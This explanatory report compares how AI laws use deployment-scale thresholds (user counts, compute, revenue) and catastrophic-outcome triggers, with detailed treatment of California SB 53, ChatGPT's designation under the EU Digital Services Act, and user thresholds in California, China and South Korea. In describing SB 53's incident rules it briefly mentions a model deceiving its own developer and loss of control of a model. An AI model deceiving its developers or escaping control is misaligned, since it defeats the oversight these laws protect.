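# Deployment-scale thresholds and catastrophic-outcome triggers in AI regulation

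## What does it mean for an AI law to be triggered by scale or by catastrophe?

A trigger is a condition in a law that, when met, brings a duty, power or liability into effect. Triggers are common outside technology. In the United States, the Fair Labor Standards Act exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from its record-keeping duties, and a bank with $250 billion or more in assets counts as "systemically important" and gets closer supervision from the Federal Reserve. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) give both examples in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024. They define a threshold, the most familiar kind of trigger, as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it.

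AI laws now use two kinds of trigger, deployment scale and catastrophic outcomes. A deployment-scale threshold depends on how widely people use a system. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines, reserves its strictest duties for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI declared that ChatGPT had reached that number, and on 31 August 2026 the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that the chatbot would count as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties.

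A catastrophic-outcome trigger depends on the risk or occurrence of very severe harm. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53, 2025) requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". In summary, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. The duty applies before any harm occurs, regardless of how many people use the model.

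A few technical terms recur in these laws. Monthly active users are the different people who use a service at least once in a month, and regulators usually ask for an average over several months. Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. US statutes use the term "foundation model" for much the same thing. Developers train such a model by running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, which lawmakers write as a power of ten, such as 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

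In the US laws discussed here, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further rounds of training that adapt or improve the model). Despite the name, the definition doesn't consider how capable a model is, so a frontier model can be less capable than one just below the threshold.

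### Three jobs a trigger can do

SB 53 is a useful specimen because it contains three triggers with three separate jobs.

A scale trigger determines whom a law covers, without regard to harm. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". If a frontier developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

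SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to explain in a plan how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and the statute's definition of that term determines which risks the plan must cover. A complete plan could omit hiring discrimination and chatbots' effects on lonely teenagers, since neither is on the statute's list.

Finally, a trigger can determine when an event calls for a response. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized counts as a critical safety incident, but so do many less serious events. Loss of control of a model counts if it injures even one person, and a model's deception of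 its own developer counts in some circumstances even if nobody is injured. Triggers that apply only once something has happened are event triggers. Other laws use them to establish liability, so that a death or a large loss can lead to a lawsuit or a fine.

Legislation can use the term "catastrophic risk" for more than one purpose. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, defines it much as California does, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill's transparency provisions use the term to specify what developers must assess and publish. Its emergency provisions allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model's development or use for up to 90 days on a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", and to renew the order on a fresh finding. A separate set of three tiers determines which companies the bill covers. The tiers start at 10^26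 operations and rise with revenue and spending on AI.

### What a trigger can measure

Bommasani and colleagues sort possible thresholds for AI developers into four groups. Developer-level thresholds measure the company, such as its head count or revenue. US workplace-safety rules, for example, partly exempt firms with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs. Cost-level thresholds measure what went into the model, such as money, data or training compute. Model-level thresholds measure what the finished model can do. Impact-level thresholds measure the model's footprint in the world, and their main example is the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users.

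"Impact" in this scheme means how much a model is used and, to some extent, what it is used for. A model that helps decide who gets a job or a benefit has more impact per user than one that writes poems. Since impact here does not mean deaths or financial losses, a comparison with catastrophic-outcome triggers needs harm as a fifth category.

| What the law measures | Example | When the answer is available | Main weakness |
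|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Revenue above $500 million (SB 53) | From last year's accounts | Small firms can build powerful models |
| Cost or compute of training | More than 10^26 operations (SB 53) | As an estimate, before training | Takes no account of how people use the model |
| Capabilities | "High-impact capabilities" (EU AI Act) | After training | Good tests are hard to build |
| Reach | 45 million monthly users (Digital Services Act) | After release | Developers of freely downloadable models may not know their users |
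| Harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries (SB 53) | As a forecast, or after the event | Forecasts are unreliable, and a count of victims comes too late to prevent anything |

Most of these measures are proxies. The paper *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes compute as a proxy for capabilities, which are in turn a proxy for risk. Each step loses information. Better algorithms let developers get the same performance from less compute, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year.

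Measuring risk directly would avoid the problem, and other industries do it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation standard that failures preventing safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. This is a full risk threshold because it specifies both a severity and a likelihood. California's definition puts a number on severity but describes likelihood only as "foreseeable" and "material". A numerical probability may imply more precision than current AI risk estimates can support, but without one, two developers could look at the same model and disagree about whether the risk exists.

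Koessler and colleagues would use compute as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, because it is easy to measure and known early. They would use capabilities to decide when a developer must add safety measures. Risk estimates should help regulators and companies choose those capability levels, but should not determine them until the estimates improve. Bommasani and colleagues also accept compute only as an initial screen. They advise against the usual company-level tests, such as head count, because these can miss a small but influential developer (their example is the Chinese company DeepSeek) and cover a large firm from another industry that is only trying AI out.

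The California legislature praised the report in SB 53's findings but based the law's thresholds on compute and revenue, the two measures with the least support in the report. Using both answers part of the criticism, because revenue matters only for a company that has already crossed the compute threshold. A supermarket chain experimenting with chatbots is therefore not covered. A small company with a dangerous model still escapes the heavier duties, and the legislature acknowledged in the findings that such models may require further legislation.

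Some harms grow with the number of people exposed, and *Legal Considerations* notes that the case for strict regulation of those harms strengthens with every user. But the same paper suggests that deployment context usually isn't enough on its own for a definition, because it shows too little about how dangerous a model is. For example, a recipe assistant and a companion app could have the same number of users but pose different risks.

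### Why scale and catastrophe are not opposites

Scale and catastrophe triggers mostly serve different purposes. A user count usually determines which companies a law covers, while a catastrophe definition usually determines which risks those companies must manage. The catastrophe definition can't bind anyone until a separate rule establishes who is covered.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk depends on its compute threshold. The definition covers only risks arising from "a frontier developer's" development, storage, use or deployment of "a frontier model", so nobody can apply it without first knowing who the frontier developers are. If the legislature had left out the compute figure and bound every company whose models posed a catastrophic risk, each company would have had to assess its models to learn whether the law required it to assess them. The least careful companies would have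 been the most likely to conclude that they were exempt. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI regulation in New York as a warning that when a regulated company alone decides whether a rule applies to it, the result may be what they call "widespread null compliance".

Having 45 million users, by contrast, is a reason to pay attention to a service but doesn't indicate which risks to look for. The Digital Services Act lists those risks separately, including illegal content and harm to minors, to users' well-being, to fundamental rights, to elections and to public security.

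Each law therefore has a threshold that determines whom it covers and a set of risks it addresses, and a fair comparison has to match thresholds with thresholds and risks with risks. A threshold can be based on users, computing operations or revenue. The risks can be a short list of extreme events or a long list of social harms. Laws usually pair user thresholds with broad harms and compute thresholds with catastrophes. There are reasons for these pairings, but they are not logically necessary. A legislature could require the services with the most users to plan for catastrophes, or require developers above a compute threshold to study their products' effects on children.

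Sometimes, though, a danger test helps decide which models a rule covers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, defined one class of models partly by their high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make chemical weapons. Yet the order's reporting duties used a threshold of 10^26 operations until the Commerce Department could write more detailed criteria, which suggests that the danger test would have been hard to apply alone. Scale can also be part of how a law defines danger. The EU AI Act includes reach in its definition of "systemic risk", so the risk depends partly on how widely a model is used.

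### Five tests of a good trigger

Whatever a trigger measures, five questions help to judge it.

Bommasani and colleagues start from the principle that a threshold's measure should match the purpose of the rule. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, describes two errors that result from a poor match: false positives, which place heavy burdens on companies that pose little risk, and false negatives, which leave dangerous companies with too little scrutiny. A measure can also become less suitable over time. In the 1990s the United States defined "supercomputer" for export control by operations per second, and had to keep raising the figure as ordinary computers caught up, until the measure became useless. Training compute may be going the same way, because developers now get better results by using more computation when a model runs (inference). *Beyond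 Training* (2026), a survey of compute thresholds, found that every existing regime it examined counted training compute and none attached duties to inference.

A threshold should use a quantity that can be measured and that outsiders can check, but the quantities that best track risk are often hard to measure. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) notes that developers can measure training compute reliably, though it may be a poor proxy for risk, while usage statistics may track risk well but be difficult to collect. Even a user count depends on who is counted. The figure of 159.1 million that Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) cite for ChatGPT in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* covers only people who use its search function.

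Some duties are useless if they take effect too late. A developer can estimate its training compute while budgeting, but it can test capabilities only once the model exists and count users only after release. A rule on choosing training data or guarding model weights during development therefore cannot sensibly take effect only when the model reaches 45 million users. The delay matters less for duties about a product's effects on the public, since those effects also begin at release.

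A fourth test is how hard a threshold is to avoid. *Legal Considerations* cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Companies can aim to stay just under a threshold, or classify their activity so that less of it counts. Training compute is fairly hard to manipulate, but risk estimates are much easier, and Koessler and colleagues warn that a threshold based on them could encourage companies to produce artificially low ones.

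SB 53 writes parts of these tests into law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. It must consider whether developers can tell early that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether "parties other than the frontier developer" can verify that a developer is covered. The department can only recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the sponsors removed that power, so changing a threshold now requires new legislation.

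The fifth test is cost, both to the companies that must comply and to the government that must supervise them. A crude proxy can do well here because a company can look up its revenue quickly, while a serious risk assessment takes specialists and time. The threshold's level matters as much as what it measures. *Frontier AI Auditing* cautions that small startups unable to afford even a basic audit might give up on launching a product. In California, lawmakers raised SB 53's revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million before the bill passed, to address opponents' concerns, according to an Assembly committee analysis.

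## How does a user-count threshold work in practice? ChatGPT under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Act applies to "intermediary services", which carry, store or help people find information provided by others. Every intermediary has a few basic duties. Companies that host content have more, and online platforms, which make their users' content public, have more still. The Act adds a final set of duties only for very large online platforms and very large online search engines.

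A service reaches that layer only if it is an online platform or online search engine, as the Act defines them, and has at least 45 million users. For ChatGPT, the first condition took longer to establish, although most of the publicity concerns the second.

### From a user count to a legal duty

The figure of 45 million is about a tenth of the EU's population. A recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law) states that once a service reaches "a significant share of the Union population", its risks may have a disproportionate impact (Council of the EU, 2022). The recital does not explain why a significant share should start at a tenth rather than, say, a fifth.

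Article 33, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces in full, requires the European Commission to reset the user threshold to a tenth of the EU's population whenever that population has risen or fallen by at least 5% since 2020. That would take a change of more than 20 million people. The Commission's *Application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), a review the Act required, put the increase at only 2.7 million.

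The Act counts "active recipients", a broader category than registered users. Anyone who sees or hears content on a platform counts, even without clicking, buying or opening an account. For a search engine, Article 3 counts people who have submitted a query and seen indexed information that the engine presents. Providers should count someone who uses both the website and the app only once "where possible", and they may leave out bots if they can do so without extra tracking. The Act doesn't oblige them to track individuals, so the result is an estimate, and someone who searches on a phone and an office computer without logging in may well be counted twice.

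Every platform and search engine must publish its number of EU users at least once every six months, averaged over the previous six months. Averaging prevents one busy month from pushing a service over the threshold, but it also delays the point at which a growing service reaches it. Suppose a service has 20 million users in January and adds 10 million a month. It passes 45 million in April, but its six-month average reaches 45 million only at the end of June, when it has 70 million users. Regulators can shorten the delay by asking for an updated figure and the data behind it.

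A service that crosses the user threshold becomes subject to the strict duties only after the Commission designates it, and the duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. The Commission can rely on the provider's own user figure or on any other information it has, but if it uses other information, it must give the company 10 working days to respond. The Commission can therefore designate a service even if the company publishes no figure.

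The process can be quick when the type of service is clear. Providers first had to publish their user figures by 17 February 2023, and the Commission made 19 designations that April. Shein, a fashion retailer, opened its site to outside sellers in the EU in June 2023. It reported 108 million users in February 2024, and the Commission designated it two months later.

In its review, the European Commission concluded that the threshold is "well calibrated" because it has caught more services than the Commission had predicted, and a wide variety of them, from app stores to adult sites. That is good evidence that the threshold finds large services, but it does little to show where the threshold should be set, because the review doesn't compare the services above it with those that have 20 or 30 million users.

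### What designation adds

By January 2027 OpenAI must assess the "systemic risks" of ChatGPT in the EU. The law's list of these risks contains no figures for deaths or damage. Under Article 34, companies must consider how severe and how probable the risks are, and under a recital they could also consider how many people a harm could affect and how hard it would be to undo.

OpenAI must repeat the assessment every year and before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks. The second requirement may be harder to meet. Slaughter and May (2026), a law firm, points out that generative AI products change rapidly through model updates and new features, and that companies have little guidance on how to assess them. The requirement also partly compensates for the fact that user thresholds take effect only after a service has many users, since a service that has already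 crossed one must assess later releases beforehand.

After the assessment, the company must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to mitigate the risks it has found. The Act suggests measures such as redesigning features, testing algorithms, verifying users' ages and marking deepfakes. The company must also pay for an independent audit of its compliance every year.

Approved outside researchers can also request internal data to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine give the example of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Researchers will be able to investigate the same question about ChatGPT. OpenAI must also keep a public archive of the advertisements it shows. It had begun showing ads in ChatGPT in 31 European countries shortly before the designation.

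The Commission supervises compliance together with Coimisiún na Meán, the media regulator in Ireland, where OpenAI has its EU base. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules, and up to 1% for supplying incorrect information to an investigation. Designation depends on a service's size and type. It is not an accusation of wrongdoing, as Search Engine Journal notes, and enforcement is a separate procedure.

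The Act also has an event trigger, Article 36, which is the closest it comes to a catastrophic-outcome trigger. It defines a crisis as an exceptional situation that seriously endangers public health or security across the EU or a large part of it. In a crisis, if a board of national regulators recommends it, the Commission may order very large services to assess whether they are contributing to the threat and to take measures of their own choosing against it. An order lasts up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more. Article 36 sets no numerical severity threshold and covers only services the Commission has already designated, so it would exclude a small service at the center of a crisis.

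### Ten months over a definition

In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT's search feature had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, nearly 2.7 times the threshold. The Commission confirmed that it was considering designation. According to Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA*, one issue was whether live search was a separate service or part of ChatGPT. OpenAI's next figure, for the six months to 31 March 2026, was 159.1 million. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* places that well below Google Search but above Bing.

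The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, about ten months after the first disclosure, compared with two months for Shein. The legal difficulty was whether a service that writes answers, instead of listing links, is a search engine. The difference had little to do with counting users. *Searching for Answers* (2026), an article on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, urged the Commission to act and described the numerical case as "unambiguous" in February.

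The Act defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" with a query on any subject and returns results "in any format" in which they can find related information. In one short public paragraph, the European Commission reasoned that ChatGPT can respond to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

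The best argument for this conclusion is the wording of the definition, because a prompt is a query and a written answer is a format. ChatGPT's search function can look through the open web, and people can make it their browser's default search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that OpenAI's own transparency reports had treated ChatGPT as subject to the Act's general rules for search engines since 2024. Excluding services that answer in prose would also let an ordinary search engine escape its duties by replacing its links with AI summaries.

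The case against the designation starts from the word "intermediary". A traditional search engine directs people to pages that others have written, whereas ChatGPT composes its own text, drawing partly on what the model learned in training, and often answers without consulting a website. Nine months before the designation, the Commission acknowledged in its review that some functions of mixed services fall outside the Act's categories because they don't pass on content from third parties. The Act lists three types of intermediary service (transmitting data, temporarily storing it to speed up transmission, and hosting it) but doesn't specify which of them a search engine is.

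The Commission has the stronger argument about the search function. The definition describes what that function does almost word for word, and the objection about self-written text applies mainly to answers that involve no search. Calling the service "hybrid" sidesteps the objection. One qualifying function is enough to put ChatGPT in the category, but the label doesn't determine how far the duties extend into the rest of the product.

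The Commission could have considered classifying ChatGPT as an online platform, which it slightly resembles because it stores material that users upload and lets them share customized versions of the chatbot. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the platform label would have given OpenAI a liability shield. Platforms are hosting services, which the Act exempts from liability for what they store at a user's request, as long as they don't know it is illegal and remove it quickly once they do. The shield might have been narrow, though, because it covers information that users supply, and a chatbot's answers come from the company's own model.

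The search engine label gives users less protection than the platform label would, though. Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, and Article 28 requires a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors, but both apply only to online platforms. Reddit and Roblox, which the Commission designated as platforms on the same day, must comply with them, while OpenAI has only the general duty to assess and reduce risks, including risks to minors.

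ChatGPT's history suggests that the type of platform matters at least as much as reach and risk. Its reach was far above the threshold for the whole ten months, but the Commission could not act on this until it had settled on a type, which then determined the duties that applied. Slaughter and May instead take the designations as confirmation that reach and risk matter more than type.

### The conversation behind the search box

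People use ChatGPT for search, but they also ask it to write and explain things, and some simply talk to it. Vermeulen and Lemoine observe that search isn't how most people experience the product.

It is uncertain whether the strict duties cover those other conversations. Stan reads the designation as covering ChatGPT's retrieval of information but not its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine also think the chat function has not been designated in its own right, but they think the duties could still apply to it. Article 34 covers risks from a service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems", and the chat function may be a related system of the search function. The European Commission allowed for this possibility when it announced that it would gain powers to investigate the functionalities behind each service and, "where applicable, any related system".

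Even if that argument fails, OpenAI would still have to examine the conversational model's effect on search. The same model writes the search answers, so its training and design affect which sources people see and how reliable the answers are. Examining those effects is a much narrower task than examining everything people use the chatbot for.

Whether the chat function counts as a related system matters for harms such as emotional dependence. A teenager might confide in ChatGPT every night for months without once causing it to search the web, and OpenAI's search figure could leave this person out. The Act covers the harm, because Article 34 lists negative effects on minors and "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being". If the chat function is a related system, OpenAI must assess and mitigate the risk of dependence. Otherwise, OpenAI could argue that the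 dependence arises in a part of the product that the Commission never designated.

The Act doesn't name emotional dependence, and the factors it requires companies to consider mostly concern social media: recommendation algorithms, content moderation, advertising and data practices. Article 34 also includes "any other relevant algorithmic system", which is broad enough to cover a language model. OpenAI will have to take a position in its first risk assessment on whether the Act covers emotional dependence and how these factors apply to ChatGPT.

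Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, a law firm's commentary, advises providers of any AI assistant with web search and a large European audience to expect designation eventually. But a companion app with 100 million EU users that doesn't search the web or publish its users' content would be neither a search engine nor a platform, so the threshold would not apply to it. The EU AI Act has separate rules for the models underneath such products, and reach is one factor in those rules. The Commission has said that generative AI may force it to reconsider the Digital Services Act's definitions in its next evaluation, due by 17 November 2027.

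### Who counts as a user

Users are also hard to count on mixed services. The leading case involves Zalando, a German online fashion retailer that sells its own stock alongside goods from outside sellers. The Commission designated it a very large online platform in April 2023, and Zalando asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. According to eucrim's *Case T-348/23*, Zalando argued that only the outside sellers' part of the site, its Partner Program, was an online platform, and therefore claimed about 30 million active recipients. The Commission counted everyone who used the site and reached a figure of more than 83 million.

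The General Court ruled for the Commission on 3 September 2025 (Court of Justice of the EU, *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal*, 2025). According to Slaughter and May's *Zalando loses its challenge against DSA VLOP designation*, the court agreed with Zalando that its site is an online platform only insofar as outside sellers use it, and not where Zalando sells its own goods. But Zalando couldn't show which of its 83 million users had seen the outside sellers' offers, so the Commission could treat all of them as exposed.

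Zalando based its figure of 30 million users on the value of sales in the Partner Program, Euronews (2025) reported. This was an odd method because the Act counts everyone who sees an offer, and most people who look at an item online don't buy it.

Under the judgment, the company must separate the users of the regulated part of its service from everybody else, and if it can't, the Commission may count everybody. OpenAI has avoided this problem by reporting a separate figure for search. But that figure depends partly on how the company has designed the chatbot, because the design affects whether a conversation involves a web search. A company with 50 million search users could drop below the threshold by making its chatbot search less often, even if just as many people used it for just as long. This hardly matters for OpenAI, whose figure is more than three times the threshold, but it could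 matter for a smaller rival.

Zalando also complained that there was no common method for counting active recipients. The Act allows the Commission to prescribe one through secondary legislation, and Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* mentions guidance that the Commission published in 2023. The complaint failed, and Zalando planned to appeal. The point is still fair, because each company first estimates its own audience, and two companies could do so differently.

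Amazon has also challenged its designation in court. OpenAI does not appear to have done so, and the deadline has probably passed, since EU law gives a company roughly two months from notification to bring such a case. With 159.1 million declared users, OpenAI would have had little to gain by disputing the count. Its natural argument would have been that ChatGPT is not an intermediary, but the Zalando judgment makes that argument harder. According to Pinsent Masons' analysis, the court held that a company can exercise some control over third-party content and still be an intermediary under the Act. However, writing text is considerably different from selecting which sellers' listings appear on a website, and the General Court has not yet ruled on a service that writes its own text.

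Small errors in counting users can put a service near the threshold on the wrong side of it. Roblox, a platform on which people make and play games, declared 46.6 million users, 1.6 million above the threshold. If one in 25 of them were a duplicate, such as a child counted twice for playing on both a tablet and a computer, the true figure would be below 45 million. A slightly lower estimate could have exempted Roblox from annual audits and pre-launch risk assessments.

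Leaving the top layer takes longer than entering it. A single six-month average of 45 million users is enough for designation, but the Commission ends a designation only after the service has stayed below that number for an uninterrupted year. The duties then continue for another four months. This delay keeps a service near the threshold from moving in and out of the strict rules with every new count. By November 2025 the Commission had ended one designation, that of Stripchat, an adult webcam site. The rule required it to establish that the site's audience had stayed below the threshold for a year, but not to consider whether the site had become safer.

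## Which other AI rules count users, and is a user the right unit?

California, China and South Korea have set user thresholds in AI-specific laws, all far below the Digital Services Act's 45 million. The duties they trigger range from embedding a hidden label in an image to assessing the safety of a whole service. California has already dropped its best-known threshold.

### A threshold that lasted eight weeks

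California passed Senate Bill 942, the AI Transparency Act, in 2024 to help people recognize AI-generated images, video and audio. It requires a "covered provider" to embed hidden data in this content identifying the company, the system and the time of creation, and to offer a free tool that reads the data. The enacted text, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), defined a covered provider as anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California and has "over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users".

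An earlier draft in LegiScan's *Bill Text* averaged users over the preceding 12 months, but the enacted definition set no period. Suppose an image app had 1.2 million users in one month and 300,000 in each of the other 11. The draft would have excluded the app, which averaged 375,000 users a month, but the enacted wording arguably covered it for at least the busy month. The definition also didn't specify whether the million users had to be in California, or whether someone who visited twice counted once or twice.

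Assembly Bill 853 (AB 853, 2025), which Sidley reproduces, kept the provider threshold at one million and delayed the Act's start to 2 August 2026. It also extended the Act to large online platforms, websites that host AI models for download, and makers of cameras and recorders. On 30 September 2026, Senate Bill 1000 (SB 1000) removed the provider threshold with immediate effect, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. The threshold had applied for 59 days. The Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California, however few people use it.

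One user count remains in the Act. SB 1000 (CalMatters, 2026) defines a large online platform as a social media, file-sharing, mass messaging or search service that had more than two million "unique monthly users" during the preceding 12 months. From 1 January 2027, these platforms must help people see the hidden data in the content they distribute.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) gives two reasons for dropping the provider threshold. Lawmakers wanted the labeling duty to reach people who download and modify open-source systems. The bill's author, Senator Becker, added that labeling costs little compared with developing a model.

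A user threshold makes the most sense if harm grows with the number of users or if small companies can't afford to comply. The harm from deepfakes hardly depends on how many users an app has. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) reports that fake nude images of 16 eighth-grade students circulated at a California middle school in February 2024, and an app with a few hundred users could have produced all of them.

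Becker's point about cost is less convincing. A person who adapts a downloaded model skips most of the expense of developing one, so the comparison fits worst for the people the change is meant to reach. SB 1000 lets providers send users to somebody else's verification tool instead of building their own, but they must still embed the label where technically feasible, and each day of violation carries a $5,000 penalty. A hobbyist who ignored the rule for 30 days could owe $150,000. The rule is also easy to evade deliberately, since the Assembly committee concedes in its analysis that common screenshot tools can strip a watermark (an identifying mark in the content).

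Neither legislative analysis explains why the figure had been one million in the first place.

### China's second look at companion chatbots

China's measures on human-like interactive AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that simulate a person's character and style of communication to provide "ongoing emotional interaction" (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). The measures exclude customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools unless they involve such interaction. The companion apps that fall outside the Digital Services Act are a central case under China's measures.

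Once a provider has at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, Article 22 requires it to carry out a safety assessment and send a report to the provincial internet regulator. A full Japanese translation of the final text, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), confirms both figures. The article doesn't set an averaging period or a deadline for the report.

The numbers of registered and active users can differ greatly. A declining app may have a million accounts that people rarely open, while a new one may have 120,000 accounts and 100,000 people who return every month. The rule covers both apps because either figure is enough.

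The user figures are one of several triggers for an assessment under Article 22. A provider must also assess its service when it launches, when new technology changes the service significantly, and when there are safety risks that could affect national security or the public interest. Regulators can demand an assessment at any time. Every provider must therefore do an assessment at launch, even with no users, and reaching the user threshold requires another assessment.

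The measures don't explain their user thresholds, which match those in the draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025. The assessment must cover the number of users, their ages, how long they use the service, and how the provider recognizes and responds to people in crisis. A provider can only guess at much of this at launch but has real data by the time it has 100,000 monthly users, which is a plausible reason to require a second assessment then.

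A user threshold this low also applies much earlier in a service's growth than the EU's. In a country of about 1.4 billion people, 100,000 users is one person in 14,000, compared with one in ten for the Digital Services Act. Many of the other duties have no size threshold. Even the smallest companion app must remind people of the time after every two hours of continuous use and step in when a user shows clear signs of suicidal intent.

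The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation endangers people's lives or health and causes actual harm, and at most 100,000 yuan in other serious cases. App stores may be the stronger means of enforcement, because they must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and can refuse to list it.

### South Korea's local representative

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, uses a user count for a narrower purpose, to help decide which foreign AI companies with no address in the country must appoint a domestic representative to deal with the authorities. The Act leaves the size thresholds to a decree. According to press reports from when the Act took effect, the requirement applies to companies that average at least 1 million daily users in South Korea or have enough revenue. The draft decree averaged daily users over the last three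 months of the previous year.

A million daily users is a higher threshold than a million monthly users. If a typical user opens a service on six days in a 30-day month, a service that averages a million daily users has five million monthly users.

| Rule | Figure | What it counts | Period | Duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AI providers | Over 1 million | Visitors or users of the system | Monthly, with no averaging rule | Hidden labels and a free tool to read them | Threshold repealed on 30 September 2026, duties remain |
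| California, online platforms | Over 2 million | Unique users | Monthly, during the preceding 12 months | Help users see the hidden data | Duties start on 1 January 2027 |
| China, companion services | 1 million or 100,000 | Registered users or active users | Total to date, or monthly | Safety assessment and report | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| South Korea, foreign AI companies | 1 million | Users in South Korea | Daily average, over three months in the draft | Appoint a domestic representative | In force since 22 January 2026 |

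The size of these user thresholds has little to do with how demanding the duties are. China requires a full safety assessment at 100,000 monthly users, while South Korea requires only a local contact at a million daily users. The Korean threshold is perhaps the easiest to defend, because having many users in a country is good evidence that a company does business there, and that is enough to justify requiring a local contact.

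### Agents, business customers and downloads

All of these rules assume that a user is roughly one person, who uses a system about as much as one person would. That assumption does not hold for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. A company that runs 1,000 agents from one account, each sending a request to a model every ten seconds, makes about 259 million requests in a 30-day month. A recipe assistant whose million users each ask one question a month handles one million requests, but it is a million times larger when size is measured by number of accounts.

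Agents would also complicate user counts under the Digital Services Act. When an agent searches the web for someone, that person may never see the results and so may not count as a user, and the search provider may exclude the agent as a bot. A search service could therefore report fewer users as its customers use agents for more of their searches.

The number of accounts can also overstate the number of people, because one person can open many. *Beyond Training* includes among its threats a user who spreads requests over many accounts to avoid notice.

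A second difficulty is that many people use a model through another company's product. If a developer sells access to a bank and the bank's chatbot serves five million people, the developer may see only one customer. China avoids part of this problem by regulating the company that provides the companion service, which usually knows its own users. But ten companion apps with 90,000 monthly users each could run on the same model. None would reach the 100,000 threshold, although together they might serve up to 900,000 people, and a flaw in the model could affect them all. Adding up the apps' figures would help only if every app reported them, and would still count someone who uses three apps as three people. The EU AI Act regulates models directly and counts business users in its own way.

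California has tried passing the duty on to licensees instead of counting end users. Under SB 1000, a provider that licenses its system to another company must notify that company of the labeling rules. If the provider learns that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the license or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. The provider doesn't have to monitor its licensees. TechNet, a technology trade group, still objected to an earlier version of the bill because providers could be liable for content that business customers generate without the providers' knowledge.

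Users are even harder to count once a developer publishes a model's weights, because people can run the model on their own machines without reporting to anybody. The number of downloads is a poor substitute for a user count, since one company may download the same model 50 times for testing, while another may download it once and copy it to 10,000 computers. This is a practical argument for California's decision to drop the provider threshold, because a rule that applies from the first user doesn't require anyone to count users.

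### Measuring the computation instead

Regulators could measure inference, the computation used to run a model, instead of counting users. Large providers already track usage to bill for it, and the measure would include work by agents and by business customers' products.

As a common rule of thumb, a typical language model performs about two operations per weight for every token (a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word), excluding the operations needed to read the prompt. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token would need about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If the recipe assistant and the company with 1,000 agents both use this model and get answers of this length, the recipe assistant's million users require 2 × 10^20 operations a month, and the company, which has a single account, requires about 5 × 10^22. The company therefore uses about 260 times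 as much computation for inference.

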